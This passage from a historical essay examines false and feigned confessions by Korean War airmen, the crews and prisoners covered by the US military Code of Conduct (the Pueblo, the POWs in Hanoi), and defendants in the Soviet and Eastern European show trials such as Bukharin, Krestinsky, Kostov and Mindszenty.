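The confessions were useful both abroad and in the camps, where the Chinese forced several of the signers to lecture other prisoners about how they had dropped the germs. The lectures usually made a big impression. A flyer who did not believe his own confession could therefore still convince a soldier who had no way of checking it. Signing was also a legal risk, because the communist states did not accept that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war protected anyone convicted of war crimes. They could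 use a confession to convict the man who wrote it and keep him after the war ended.

Frank Schwable, a Marine colonel and the chief of staff of an air wing, signed a detailed confession to germ warfare after months of isolation and interrogation. He retracted it after his release in 1953. The next year he told a military court of inquiry that he had always known his wing had not used germ weapons, but that the conferences and missions he made up had come to seem real to him as he wrote about them. The court recommended no disciplinary action. Lifton's Chinese subjects Chao and Hu, whose convictions had blurred as they wrote, described something similar, but Schwable came to half believe only some of the scenes he had invented.

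Other flyers also retracted their confessions once they were free. In October 1953, Charles Mayo, a surgeon speaking for the United States, told a United Nations committee that if anything was surprising, it was how many prisoners had continued "to act like men", whether or not they had signed a confession. The flyers were also under pressure to retract, since men who stood by their confessions would have faced an angry public and possibly prosecution at home. Biderman's account of how flyers had to compose their stories from guesswork and irrelevant events in their own lives is a better reason to disbelieve the confessions than the retractions alone.

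### The charge of moral collapse

Early in the war, most news reports about prisoners in *The New York Times* concerned atrocities against them. By 1954, more than three-quarters dealt with their misbehaviour. In 1957, the journalist Eugene Kinkead argued in *The New Yorker* that the camps had exposed a massive moral failure. He thought the men had collaborated so much and resisted so little mainly because they were weak, and he ultimately blamed the basic institutions of American society. He expanded the argument into a book, *In Every War But One*.

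Biderman replied in *March to Calumny* (1963) that the prisoners had behaved much as captives had in earlier wars, and that hunger, cold and neglect explained the deaths better than weak character did.

The best evidence for Kinkead's view is Segal's comparison of 579 of the returned soldiers. More than three-quarters of the participators had faced little or no threat or physical abuse, and 92 per cent had responded to offers of reward, while 90 per cent of the resisters had not responded to such offers. The participators also came home in better physical health. The Defense Advisory Committee heard of men who hoarded food, stole from the dying and informed on prisoners who planned to escape. These acts are hard to excuse as playing it cool, and other prisoners considered informing as unforgivable as treason.

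But the figures on abuse are weaker evidence than they seem. The Chinese used force on men who refused to cooperate, so men who agreed early would have suffered little of it, however frightened they were. The rewards for cooperating included food and medicine, in camps where many of the men had watched others starve. Calling a man an opportunist for accepting them ignores what he had reason to fear if he declined.

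Segal also found that participators and resisters did not differ significantly in age, education, religion, rank or region of origin, which makes it difficult to blame a particular kind of upbringing. This does not rule out a general decline in American character, because all the men in the study were American. Testing that would require a comparison with prisoners from earlier wars, and the committee's historical survey includes some. In the Civil War, about 3,170 captured Union soldiers joined the Confederate forces and about 5,452 captured Confederates joined the Union army. By comparison, Americans captured in Korea very rarely changed sides.

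The men's lack of preparation explains more of their conduct than moral weakness does. Biderman, in *Captivity Lore and Behavior in Captivity*, reports that very few former prisoners had seriously considered that they might be captured, and that their most common complaint was that nobody had told them what to expect. The committee also blamed poor preparation, especially the men's ignorance of politics, and a new Code of Conduct followed. Yet Biderman suggested in 1959 that the men had resisted indoctrination so well because they disliked ideology of any kind. If he was right, their lack of interest in politics made them worse at arguing with their captors but also harder to convert.

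### The men who stayed

At the end of the war, 21 Americans and one Briton refused to go home and went to China, while about two-thirds of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan instead of returning to the mainland, according to the introduction to *The Hijacked War*. The American public was nevertheless shocked, and many people concluded that the Chinese had "brainwashed" the 21. Salmon (2016) notes in the newspaper column *Corporate brainwashing* that the communist methods later turned out to be primitive.

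The Defense Advisory Committee believed that few of the 21 were sincere converts. Some were accused of informing, and the committee thought that opportunism and fear of reprisals had influenced part of the group. An American broadcast had told the men that they would not face desertion charges if they returned, but it did not promise to overlook informing. A man who had informed on others for food or favours therefore had reason to stay and keep professing communism, whether or not he believed in it. Most of the 21 eventually left China, which is consistent with the committee's doubts but does not confirm them, since a sincere convert could also have become disillusioned there.

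## The US military Code of Conduct and false compliance

President Dwight Eisenhower issued the Code of Conduct in Executive Order 10631 on 17 August 1955 to tell American servicemen how to behave in combat and captivity. The committee that had studied the prisoners of the Korean War recommended it. Those prisoners had cooperated far more often than they had converted, so the articles on captivity were mainly a response to compliance.

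The Code has six articles, all in the first person. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10631* (1955) prints them with their later amendments. In Article I, the service member declares that he is prepared to give his life for his country. In Article II he promises never to surrender of his own free will, and in Article III to keep resisting if captured, to try to escape, and to refuse special favours and parole (release or privileges in return for a promise, such as not to escape). In Article IV he promises to keep faith with other prisoners, do nothing that might harm them, and take command if he is senior or obey whoever is. Article V deals with interrogation, and in Article VI he accepts responsibility for his actions.

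In the 1955 wording of Article V, a prisoner was "bound to give only name, rank, service number and date of birth". He would evade further questions "to the utmost of my ability" and make no oral or written statement disloyal to his country and its allies or harmful to their cause. Only the promise to evade questions is limited by the prisoner's ability, so a man who invents a war crime to stop a beating breaks his word more plainly than one who lets slip a true detail about his unit. The promise not to make disloyal statements applies whether or not the prisoner believes them.

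### Silence or worthless answers

The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, which drafted the Code, treated name, rank, number and date of birth as a first line of defence. It wanted the services to train men to fall back to other positions if coercion drove them from it. At the last position, a prisoner would still refuse to reveal vital military information or to be disloyal. This allowed more than the word "only" in Article V suggested, and the services taught the article in different ways. The Air Force prepared its crews to use ruses and evasive answers once silence failed, while the other services put more emphasis on the four facts.

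The case for silence was partly that a frightened prisoner can remember a simple rule but has trouble judging which answers are harmless. An interrogator can do little with a service number, but prisoners in Korea had moved in small steps from trivial admissions to signed statements, and captors have turned answers to personal questions, and even questionnaires, into propaganda.

The argument for fallback positions was that hardly anyone can stay silent under prolonged torture. A prisoner who believes he must give only his name, rank, service number and date of birth has failed by that standard once he says anything else, and he has no instructions for what to do next. He may decide that he is a traitor and stop resisting. If he has practised giving vague or useless answers, he can keep resisting after he starts to talk.

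### The crew of the *Pueblo*

On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in international waters. Their gunfire killed one of the crew, and they held the other 82 men for eleven months. According to *The Release of the Crew of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)* (Cox, 2019), the captain, Commander Lloyd Bucher, refused for 36 hours to sign a confession that he had been spying in North Korean waters. His interrogators beat him, staged a mock execution and showed him a disfigured torture victim. He signed when they threatened to shoot his crew one by one and put a gun to the head of the youngest sailor in front of him.

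After Commander Lloyd Bucher of the USS *Pueblo* signed the confession, his North Korean captors rewarded him with a huge plate of eggs, which he could not eat. He then tried to drown himself in a bucket of water, according to Time's *The Pueblo*. He felt ashamed even though he knew he had not meant a word of the confession and had signed it to save his men.

The North Koreans wanted further confessions, and Bucher made his more absurd over the months. Cox prints the final version in full. In it, Bucher takes his orders from "Fleet General Barney Google", a comic-strip character, collects humpback whale counts for warmongers, and swears to its truth on the honour of the Great Speckled Bird, the subject of a country hymn. He also says he wishes to "paean" the North Korean navy, a word he pronounced "pee-on". The rest is close enough to the style of communist confessions that his captors accepted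 it. Some of the airmen in Korea had also hidden messages in their confessions, but Bucher mocked the confession form itself.

The crew did the same in photographs. When the North Koreans posed them for propaganda pictures, some of the men raised their middle fingers and said it was a Hawaiian good luck sign. The North Koreans learned what the gesture meant after an American press article revealed it. According to the naval history blog Station HYPO, the guards began demanding to know more about the sign, and the better treatment of the previous weeks ended. Severe beatings followed, during a period the crew called Hell Week.

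The joke worked only if people at home understood it and the captors did not. A hidden message can reassure people at home and ruin a propaganda picture, but once those people discuss it openly, the captors punish the prisoners. The crew had no control over what American journalists printed.

The US government eventually made a false confession of its own. North Korea demanded an admission that the ship had been spying in its waters, an apology and a promise not to do so again. In December 1968, the American negotiator, Major General Gilbert Woodward, announced that he was signing the document only to free the crew, and then signed it. The wife of a State Department official had suggested the idea. Cox thinks the North Koreans accepted it because they controlled what their own people heard. If so, a confession that its signer had disowned in advance could still be useful at home, even if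 it was worthless abroad.

A Navy court of inquiry examined Bucher's conduct early in 1969. Its five admirals unanimously recommended a court-martial on five counts, including letting the North Koreans seize the ship while he still had the power to resist and failing to destroy classified material. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, one of the admirals thought Bucher should get a medal for his leadership in prison. Navy Secretary John Chafee overruled the court in May, saying, "They have suffered enough." The case against Bucher concerned how he had lost the ship. Almost all officers agreed that he had led his men admirably in captivity, although he had signed the kind of statement that Article V prohibits.

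The inquiry did not settle whether the Code had applied, and Navy lawyers later reversed their position on the question in testimony to Congress. The Korean War had ended in an armistice, so legally the two countries were still at war, but the Navy had sent the ship out assuming that peacetime rules would protect it. Giving only name, rank and number was also of little use to men whose complete personnel files had been captured with the ship. Some of them were tortured for withholding information that the North Koreans already had.

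The Navy nevertheless rewarded those who had held out. Sergeant Robert Hammond, a Marine, received the Navy Cross for his "unyielding resistance", and several others received lesser medals. Bucher received no award for his conduct in captivity. The Navy seems to have excused yielding under such pressure while honoring resistance, a less demanding standard than the wording of Article V.

### Prisoners in North Vietnam

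American airmen captured by North Vietnam faced a longer test of the Code. From 1965 to 1969 their captors regularly tortured them for confessions, biographies and broadcasts, often by binding a man's arms with ropes and forcing them up behind his back until he agreed to cooperate. Most of the men tortured eventually gave their interrogators something, and many were ashamed of it. By tapping in code on the walls, they learned from their neighbours that almost everyone else had given in too.

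James Stockdale, a Navy pilot shot down in September 1965, became one of the prisoners' senior officers. In *Courage Under Fire*, a lecture he published in 1993, he recalls younger prisoners telling him they could not refuse every degrading demand. They asked him to choose which demands everyone should refuse until tortured again. He wanted to give orders that men could obey, and he decided that repeating the four-facts rule would be useless because no one could keep to it under torture.

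Stockdale summed up his main orders as BACK US. Prisoners should not bow in public, should stay off the air, and should not admit to crimes or kiss their captors goodbye when they left. "US" stood for unity over self. The orders dealt mainly with what outsiders might see or hear. A prisoner could bow to a guard in his cell, where it was only a humiliation, but bowing in front of a crowd or a camera was propaganda. Stockdale followed the same reasoning in 1969, when his captors prepared to film him. He cut his scalp with a razor and beat his own face with a stool until they could not use him on film.

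Other senior officers gave similar guidance, and the prisoners developed a routine. A man held out until he could no longer bear the torture, then gave as little as he could, preferably something false or useless. Afterwards he recovered, and when the interrogators came back he made them start again. The North Vietnamese still got statements, but the routine made them spend time and effort on each one. It also meant that a man who had broken under torture knew what his duty was the next morning.

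In May 1966, the North Vietnamese tortured Jeremiah Denton, another Navy pilot, to make him cooperate in a television interview. While he answered questions, he blinked the word "torture" in Morse code, pretending that the lights hurt his eyes, and American naval intelligence read the message. He also said aloud that he supported his government's position, whatever it was. By appearing to comply, Denton was able to tell the Americans about the torture, which left his captors worse off than if they had not held the interview.

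Mocking captors was as risky in Hanoi as in North Korea. Nels Tanner, a Navy pilot, confessed under torture that two officers from his ship had faced courts-martial for refusing to fly. He named them as Clark Kent, Superman's alter ego, and Ben Casey, a television doctor. When the North Vietnamese discovered the joke, they tortured him again and kept him in irons for about four months.

After the prisoners came home in 1973, the services did not prosecute men for statements they had been tortured into making. Stockdale accused two senior officers of collaborating willingly, but the Navy dismissed the charges and censured the two men instead. Another officer made the same accusation against a group of enlisted men, and the services dropped that case too.

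### The amendments and current instructions

Some officers who reviewed the Vietnam experience opposed changing Article V, arguing that relaxing it would weaken prisoners' resistance from the start. Others wanted to leave more decisions to the men in the camps. The staff college study *Article III of the Code of Conduct* (Sommercamp, 1973) recommended giving the prisoners' own commanders the authority to interpret the Code, which is roughly what Stockdale had done without permission.

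The Defense Review Committee (1976) then examined the whole Code, including its legal status and the rules on disclosing information. Carter (1977), in *Executive Order 12017*, replaced "bound to give only" with "required to give", explaining that certain words had caused "confusion resulting in training divergencies". The new wording made the four facts the minimum a prisoner must give, as in the Geneva Convention, instead of a limit on what he may say. According to *Code of Conduct*, an article from the military's news service, DVIDS, the change was meant to give prisoners some discretion when they faced torture. The promise to make no disloyal statements remained. In 1988, President Ronald Reagan removed the gender-specific terms, so the "American fighting man" of Article I became an American.

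The fullest public explanation of the amended article is the Department of Defense's *Code of Conduct (CoC) Training and Education* (2001). The department calls it "unrealistic" to expect a prisoner to spend years reciting only the four facts, and allows him to talk to his captors about health, welfare and the running of the camp. If they question him about anything else, he may claim a poor memory, ignorance or failure to understand. Service members at the highest risk of capture also learn ruses to use when these claims fail.

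In older terms, the department permits dissimulation (concealing the truth) but bars most simulation (feigning something false). A prisoner may hide what he knows and pretend to be stupid. He must try not to sign confessions, criticise himself, record propaganda or appeal to other prisoners to comply, even if he means none of it.

The department also admits that a skilled interrogator who uses every method of coercion will probably get some degree of compliance from a prisoner, short of killing him. It therefore tells the prisoner to "bounce back" as soon as he can and resist the next demand to the utmost, even if he gave in to the last one under torture. The prisoners in Hanoi worked out essentially the same routine for themselves.

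The department separates a "resister", who complies only after physical or mental torture, from a "collaborator", whose conduct it calls "reprehensible". It tells other prisoners to help the resister recover his strength, and to keep the collaborator away from secrets but try to win him back. The distinction depends on what made a man comply, not on his private beliefs. A prisoner who despises communism but records a broadcast for better food is a collaborator. The men in Korea who said they had only been pretending to cooperate would be collaborators too, unless someone had tortured them first.

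By October 2025 the department no longer listed this instruction as current. A directive from the Department of Defense (2009), last changed in 2017, still requires military organisations to train people in the Code, under a newer instruction that the department does not release to the public. The December 2025 version of the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency's *Publications* page lists Joint Staff manuals for survival and resistance training "in Support of the Code of Conduct". The six articles remain in force, but the public cannot check whether the detailed guidance on yielding and recovering has changed since 2001.

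### Harm to others and the limits of endurance

A confession that its author does not believe can still do harm. Captors can use it on other prisoners, as the Chinese did with the flyers' lectures on germ warfare. They can also use it to convict the man who signed it, a danger the Defense Department still warned of in 2001. Broadcasting it can help the enemy's cause abroad. And a captor who easily gets a statement from one prisoner has a reason to try the same method on the next, which may be the best argument for making statements hard to get.

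Time doubted that such harm justified the Code's requirement that brave men like Bucher endure vicious treatment rather than sign false confessions "of dubious value anyway". This is a fair point about the American public, which knew how North Korea had obtained the confessions. It is weaker for the audiences the captors most needed to convince, who heard only the captors' version, such as North Koreans in 1968 or the soldiers who listened to the flyers.

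A more basic objection is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Lawyers trace this principle back to the Roman jurist Celsus. If torture can break almost anyone, many prisoners cannot keep a promise never to make a disloyal statement, and it is unjust to blame them for breaking it. The department has largely accepted this by requiring effort instead of success. A prisoner must resist as long as he can and then try again, which is possible even for a man who breaks every time.

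No one, including the prisoner himself, can measure how long he could have held out. Fear makes people overestimate what they are about to suffer, so a prisoner may give in sincerely believing he has reached his limit when he has not. Stockdale's men dealt with this by agreeing to refuse certain things until the guards actually used torture. The rule was harsh, but it spared each man from judging his own limit while an interrogator threatened him.

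The principle does not cover Bucher, because he was able to refuse. He had refused for 36 hours and could presumably have kept refusing while his crew were killed. Article V required him not to sign, while Article IV required him to keep faith with his fellow prisoners and do nothing that might harm them. He could not do both if the North Koreans meant to carry out their threats, and he could not find out whether they did without risking the life of a nineteen-year-old sailor.

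## Confessions in the Soviet and Eastern European show trials

The confession that Commander Bucher parodied in North Korea belonged to a genre that Soviet courts had made famous thirty years earlier. At three public trials in Moscow between August 1936 and March 1938, men who had led the Russian Revolution confessed to being spies, wreckers and murderers. These were show trials, which the authorities staged for their political effect on the public, with the verdicts and confessions prepared in advance. The state shot most of the men who confessed.

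The first trial had 16 defendants, led by Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, both former close associates of Lenin. The second had 17. The 21 men in the third included Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist in the 1920s, and Genrikh Yagoda, who had run the secret police (the NKVD) when it prepared the first trial. Prosecutors claimed all of them had plotted with the exiled Leon Trotsky. A Commission of Inquiry headed by the American philosopher John Dewey examined the first two trials and found the confessions false where they implicated Trotsky and his son, which in its view discredited the trials as a whole.

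Eastern European governments copied the method after the Second World War, especially after Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948. Hungary tried Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of its Catholic Church, in February 1949, and László Rajk, a former interior minister, that September. Bulgaria tried Traicho Kostov, the second-ranking member of its Communist Party, in December. In November 1952 Czechoslovakia tried Rudolf Slánský, until recently the party's general secretary, with 13 others, and hanged 11 of the 14.

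Western observers could understand how police might force a man to sign a false statement, but they found it much harder to explain why he would repeat it in open court. *Communist "Trials"* (1949), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, repeated a British columnist's objections to the usual explanations. He argued that torture ought to leave traces, and that nobody can threaten the relatives of a celibate priest whose parents are dead. He leaned towards a combination of drugs and hypnotism. His point about relatives did not fit Cardinal Mindszenty, whose mother was in the house when the police arrested him.

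### How interrogators prepared a defendant

Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, attributed the confessions to ordinary police methods. The two New York physicians, consultants to the US Department of Defense, examined people recently released from communist prisons, some of them over months. For information about the police, they relied on experts they could not name. They reported that the Soviet secret police school had no psychologists or psychiatrists on its staff, and that its instructors taught tricks learned from police work, many of them older than the Revolution.

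Soviet interrogators used isolation, sleeplessness, forced standing, and harshness broken by sudden kindness. Captured airmen met similar methods in Korea because the Chinese had adapted theirs from the Russians. Hinkle and Wolff describe how the Soviet methods affected a prisoner over time. After four to six weeks alone, he had often stopped washing, wept, and wanted company so badly that he might say whatever his listener seemed to expect. After 18 to 24 hours of standing, his legs began to swell, and eventually his kidneys stopped working and he became delirious. The interrogator rejected every version of his story as incomplete and kept questioning him until they agreed on a text.

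The study's most useful idea for understanding feigned compliance is what Hinkle and Wolff call the "way out". The interrogator offered wording that let the prisoner give in by degrees while keeping "some shred of belief that by his own standards he has not capitulated". For example, a priest who felt that he had failed as a Christian could confess to having sinned against "the people". William Oatis, an American reporter imprisoned in Czechoslovakia, could agree that his actions were a crime under local law, and foreigners like him told themselves that nobody at home would believe the confession. A veteran communist could admit "objective" guilt, since party doctrine counted opposition to the leadership as help to its enemies. Some of the airmen in Korea also admitted "objective" guilt.

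Hinkle and Wolff also explain why so few defendants retracted their confessions in court. The police chose who would stand public trial and kept back any prisoner who seemed unreliable. For every Soviet citizen who appeared at a public trial, thousands went before closed military tribunals, and police panels sentenced others without any trial. Béla Szász, a Hungarian official whom the police tortured in preparing the Rajk case, refused to confess, and a court sentenced him in secret. Defendants who did reach the courtroom looked well because they had rested and eaten for some weeks, and they knew that if they changed their stories they would return to the same interrogators.

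The study understates physical violence. Hinkle and Wolff thought the Soviet police rarely beat prisoners, though they allowed that brutality rose whenever the leaders felt insecure. In 1956, the year the study appeared, Nikita Khrushchev read to a closed party congress a telegram in which Stalin confirmed that the Central Committee had permitted "physical pressure" since 1937. The archives hold stronger evidence. That July Ivan Serov, head of the KGB, sent Vyacheslav Molotov, once Stalin's closest lieutenant, a review of the 1938 trial. The review, translated in *Trotsky's 'Prediction' About Rakovsky*, concluded that the defendants had confessed mostly under compulsion and that the confessions were untrue. Serov wrote during Khrushchev's campaign against Stalin's memory, but he was admitting the crimes of his own organisation, and Molotov's commission still declined to clear Bukharin.

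### Families, promises and rehearsals

Threats to relatives were credible because the police really did arrest them. Bukharin had a young wife and a baby son when he went to prison. Promises worked because a man facing execution had nothing else to hope for. Alexander Orlov, a Soviet intelligence defector, wrote that Stalin personally promised Zinoviev and Kamenev their lives. Orlov's stories are not always reliable, but if Stalin made the promise, he broke it within hours of the verdict. Later defendants knew this, which must have weakened the offer, though some had seen the court spare a few men in 1937. The court spared three more in 1938, but the NKVD shot them in September 1941 as the German army approached their prison.

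Hungarians long believed a similar story about Rajk, in which János Kádár, his successor as interior minister, visited him in prison and promised him a new life in the Soviet Union if he confessed. A transcript that came to light after 1989 records Kádár and another minister pressing Rajk to admit that he was an enemy, and Rajk refusing. The transcript does not settle whether anyone made the promise later. But it shows that Rajk had to be worn down before he confessed, which counts against Hinkle and Wolff's remark that he did so obediently, like a proper Bolshevik.

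Rehearsal explains how fluently people testified at the show trials better than it explains what they said. The script for Mindszenty's trial was poor. *The Modern Inquisition* (Dewar, 1953) describes the testimony of Béla Ispánky, a priest whom the prosecution presented as one of the cardinal's spies. Ispánky said that he had written his reports on waxed paper that left no visible marks. The presiding judge told him that he had used chemical ink, and later that he had used ordinary notepaper, and Ispánky agreed both times. Accepting each correction from the judge shows that a witness is reciting, even if he looks calm.

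The fullest account by a defendant is *The Confession* (1968), by Artur London, Czechoslovakia's deputy foreign minister and one of the three men in the Slánský trial who escaped hanging. His interrogators deprived him of sleep, kept him on his feet and threatened his family. They made him sign small, partly true statements and then rewrote them in criminal language, so that old comrades from the Spanish Civil War became a Trotskyist group. He then memorized his testimony. London still thought of himself as a communist, and the interrogators told him that a communist would trust the Party and sign. This weakened him because he did not know how to fight people who spoke in the Party's name, but by his account the appeals to loyalty succeeded only once he was exhausted. His wife Lise, also a communist, heard his confession on the radio, believed it, and wrote to the authorities condemning him.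 He told her the truth when she was able to visit him in prison.

### Koestler's explanation

*Darkness at Noon* (1940), a novel by Arthur Koestler, made loyalty the most famous explanation for the confessions. Koestler was a Hungarian-born writer who had left the Communist Party in 1938. His hero, Rubashov, is an old revolutionary held in a prison modelled on Moscow's. Rubashov no longer thinks the leader is right, but all his life he has put the Party above any individual's conscience, and he has sacrificed other people on that principle. His interrogators ask him to apply it to himself. He can help keep the movement united by publicly calling his opposition criminal, and he has already rejected, in other people's cases, every argument he might use to refuse, so he confesses as a last service to the Party.

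Hinkle and Wolff accepted loyalty to the Party as the explanation for the Old Bolsheviks' confessions. Zinoviev and Kamenev had twice left the Party in disgrace, recanted and returned, so confession was a familiar ritual to them. Hinkle and Wolff compare such men to soldiers who march to their deaths on the stupid orders of an officer they hate. But neither doctor had examined any of these defendants. They report, with the words "it is said", that interrogators and prisoners wept together once they had agreed on the confessions. The story may well go back to Walter Krivitsky, a defector who published a colleague's account of such a scene in 1939. Koestler later cited Krivitsky in support of his novel. If Krivitsky was the source, the two best-known versions of the loyalty theory rely on the same second-hand story.

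Critics objected that Koestler had generalized from an exception and dignified a process that relied on beatings. Koestler replied that he had only meant to describe a certain type of old Bolshevik, and the novel contains another prisoner tortured by the police into giving evidence against Rubashov. In his 1973 biography of Bukharin, the American historian Stephen Cohen challenged the theory in its strongest case. Many readers took Bukharin to be the model for Rubashov, but Cohen argued that he had not served Stalin in court and had instead used the trial to defend his record in coded language.

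Some defendants did describe their motives as Koestler had imagined them. Several of the men condemned with Slánský wrote last letters to the party leader, Klement Gottwald, which investigators found in the archives in the 1960s. Ludvík Frejka, an economist, wrote that he had confessed to try to do his duty to the working people and the Party. Otto Šling, a regional party secretary, wrote that he had never been a spy.

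These letters help to distinguish three kinds of confession that sounded the same to the public in court. A defendant who is pretending knows that the charges are false and recites them for some reason of his own, such as his children's safety. A defendant who has collapsed says whatever will end the pressure, and for a time he may be unable to tell what he did from what the interrogator suggested. A defendant performing a last service also knows that the charges are false, but he confesses because he thinks it will help a cause he still believes in, so he is acting on his convictions rather than hiding them. Frejka claimed to be performing a service. Šling had either pretended or collapsed, and the denial he wrote on the eve of his execution cannot show which.

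### Krestinsky's one day

Nikolai Krestinsky, a former deputy foreign minister, was the only defendant in the Moscow trials to reject the whole of his confession in court. In the official record of 2 March 1938, in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Bukharin and his Trial*, the accused plead guilty in turn until Krestinsky replies, "I plead not guilty. I am not a Trotskyite." When the prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky, asked why he had confessed during the investigation, Krestinsky said he had done so in order to retract the confession in court, because he was convinced that a denial made in prison would never reach the leaders of the Party and the government.

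The next day Krestinsky pleaded guilty to everything, saying that shame had made him deny the truth. Socialist Standard's *Another Russian Sacrificial Feast*, published in Britain soon after the trial, repeated a hearsay report that the police had arrested his wife overnight and brought him face to face with her. Better evidence came from the former head of the medical unit at Moscow's Lefortovo prison, who told investigators in 1956 that guards had once brought Krestinsky to her unconscious from an interrogation, his back one continuous wound. Serov's review also undermined the central charge against him. The NKVD had been watching Trotsky abroad, but its files contained no record of the 1933 meeting at which Krestinsky had supposedly taken orders from him.

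Krestinsky seems to have feigned his confession for a purpose until 2 March and to have broken down the next day. The state shot him within two weeks, so he could not explain it later. Two of his co-defendants lived longer and talked about the case to cellmates. Christian Rakovsky, a former ambassador, said that the trial had been a farce and that his interrogator threw the crumpled statement in his face whenever he worded it badly. Sergei Bessonov, a diplomat who had contradicted Krestinsky in court, called the whole case an NKVD invention. The cellmates were police informers, whose reports Serov quoted. Both prisoners had an interest in claiming innocence, and Rakovsky was hoping for a review of his case, but their cellmates could do nothing for them, and saying such things in a Soviet prison was dangerous.

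### Bukharin

In September 1936, according to Serov, Vyshinsky sent Stalin a draft order to close the case against Bukharin for lack of evidence. The NKVD then arrested Bukharin's former students and collected new testimony. Bukharin denied everything and asked for a commission to check the contradictions in the testimony. In February 1937, expecting arrest, he composed a letter "to a future generation of party leaders" and had his wife, Anna Larina, memorize it because a written copy would have been too dangerous to keep. In it he said that he had never been a traitor and asked future leaders to clear his name. Larina spent about twenty years in camps and exile, repeating the letter to herself so that she would not forget it. A Soviet newspaper printed it in December 1987, and the authorities cleared Bukharin two months later.

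Bukharin held out in prison for about three months before he confessed. In court he pleaded guilty to the charges as a whole and accepted responsibility for all the crimes of the "bloc" of conspirators, whether or not he had known of them. He then denied nearly every specific crime Vyshinsky accused him of, including spying, ordering the murder of the Leningrad party chief Sergei Kirov, and planning to kill Lenin in 1918. The trial's evidence consisted of confessions, and he remarked that relying on a defendant's confession was a medieval principle of law. Yet his last plea, in Marxists Internet Archive's *Moscow Trials. The Case of Bukharin*, contains no hint of irony. He told the judges that he and the other defendants had become "traitors to the Socialist fatherland" and were separated from them by a barrier.

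Cohen took the denials as the real message and the general plea as what Bukharin had to concede to deliver it. Koestler's readers could cite the last speech in support of his interpretation. Bukharin's letter to Stalin of 10 December 1937, which became public long after both men had written, partly supports each of them. In it he swore that he was innocent of the crimes he had admitted and said he had seen no way out except to confirm them. Even Furr and Bobrov (2007), who defend the charges, concede in *Nikolai Bukharin's First Statement of Confession in the Lubianka* that he denied his guilt in this letter. Bukharin also promised not to retract in public, and suggested that a great political idea might lie behind the purge and that his own fate hardly mattered in comparison.

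That last thought could be Rubashov's. But Bukharin was writing to the one man who could save him, and begging for a meeting with his wife and son and for poison instead of a bullet, so his expressions of loyalty may also have been a performance. His letter to future leaders was not addressed to anyone who could save him, which makes it a better guide to his convictions. However, he composed it before his arrest, so it cannot show how a year in prison affected them. He had not collapsed, at least by March 1938, since a broken man could not have argued with Vyshinsky for days. He was most likely pretending, chiefly for his family's sake, while still believing enough in the Party to find some comfort in the idea that his death might be useful to it.

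### Kostov's retraction

Unlike Krestinsky, Kostov held out. He was a convinced communist with a reputation for toughness. In 1924 he had thrown himself from a fourth-floor window while in police custody, which left him with a deformed back. Dewar, quoting the official Sofia transcript, shows that he came to court in December 1949 willing to criticise himself at length. He pleaded guilty to an "incorrect attitude" towards the Soviet Union, mainly for bargaining over trade and withholding prices, and to attacking the Bulgarian leader, Georgi Dimitrov, too sharply. He then denied giving in to Bulgaria's wartime police, working for British intelligence or conspiring with Tito, and he refused to confirm his written deposition.

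The prosecutor made matters worse by asking Kostov whether the police had tortured him in 1942 and whether he had still told them nothing incriminating. Kostov said yes to both. The court soon stopped questioning him and read out the deposition instead. In his final speech, Kostov's own lawyer told the judges to listen for sincere repentance in Kostov's tone of voice, rather than "mask and dissimulation". When Kostov used his final statement to deny again that he had been a spy, his lawyer apologised for defending him. TIME's *Bulgaria* reported that the audience drowned out Kostov's denial with hisses. The state hanged him nine days after the trial opened.

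Kostov's stand is the strongest objection to loyalty as a general explanation. He accepted, in the Party's own vocabulary, its right to condemn his opinions, but he would not lie for it. Devotion could therefore lead one communist to confess and another to refuse. The authorities still wanted a confession, and Feliks (1949), in *Kostov Execution Oils Single-Party Election Farce in Bulgarian Vote*, reported the Party's announcement that Kostov had confessed again before he died, a claim nobody outside the prison could check. According to Hinkle and Wolff, the Eastern European police avoided the risk of another public refusal with Slánský by recording his trial in private and broadcasting selections.

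### Mindszenty's warning

Cardinal Mindszenty disavowed his confession before he made it. He had been lenient with Catholics who did wrong under communist pressure, but he told his clergy in a message that he would not extend this leniency to any priest, monk or nun. According to TIME's *Hungary*, as the police convoy approached his house on 26 December 1948, he added a note on the envelope saying that if the clergy heard he had confessed, or even saw his genuine signature, they should attribute it to "human frailty". The Press dated the warning to November and quoted him as declaring any confession void in advance.

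The police got round this by having him withdraw the warning in court. He told the judge that he now saw many things he had not seen when he wrote it, and that nobody had forced him to confess. The Spectator's *Cardinal, Communists and Church* observed at the time that nobody could know for certain which statement was true unless the cardinal was one day free, and in his right mind, to say.

Newspapers reported that Cardinal Mindszenty had admitted everything, but in his plea he said he felt guilty to the extent that he had committed many of the acts in the indictment, and he denied plotting to overthrow the republic. The Times correspondent, quoted in *Letter From Catholic Cardinal Of Hungary To Minister Of Justice* (1949), saw no sign that anyone had treated him violently. Before the trial, Mindszenty had written to the minister of justice, admitting the acts, offering to withdraw from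 office for a time, and asking not to be tried. Dewar inferred from the letter that the interrogators had led him to believe in a bargain. He also thought they had used the other prisoners against Mindszenty. The prosecution said that Ispánky had "gravely damaged" the economy by selling two hundred dollars on the black market, wording that made the offence punishable by death. In court, Mindszenty asked to take the blame for everything himself. Dewar thought he had made a sincere compromise to protect his church and his co-defendants.

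Mindszenty gave his own account after the Hungarian uprising of 1956 freed him. In Mindszenty and Vecsey's *They Tortured Both My Soul And My Body*, he recalled being questioned in shifts for sixteen days and nights, which left him in a daze. When the interrogators gave him typed pages to sign, he added "C.F." to his name and told them it meant a cardinal without an office. It stood for *coactus feci*, Latin for "I did this under force", which Hungarians had put on extorted confessions under Turkish rule. The interrogators worked this out within the hour and started again. According to TIME's summary of the memoirs he published in the 1970s, the police had also stripped him, drugged him and beaten him with a rubber truncheon over five weeks. Hinkle and Wolff had found no reason to think he received anything except stimulants and perhaps sedatives, and in his condition he would have had difficulty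 judging what was in his food.

His account explains the signature better than Dewar's does, but Dewar could still be right about the rest. On the sixteenth day he was still alert enough to deceive his interrogators, so he was pretending at that point, and they had to break him afterwards. Even then, he kept distinguishing between the acts and the plot, and offered to step aside only temporarily. The court sentenced him to life imprisonment.

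## Tenkō, the recantations of Japanese communists

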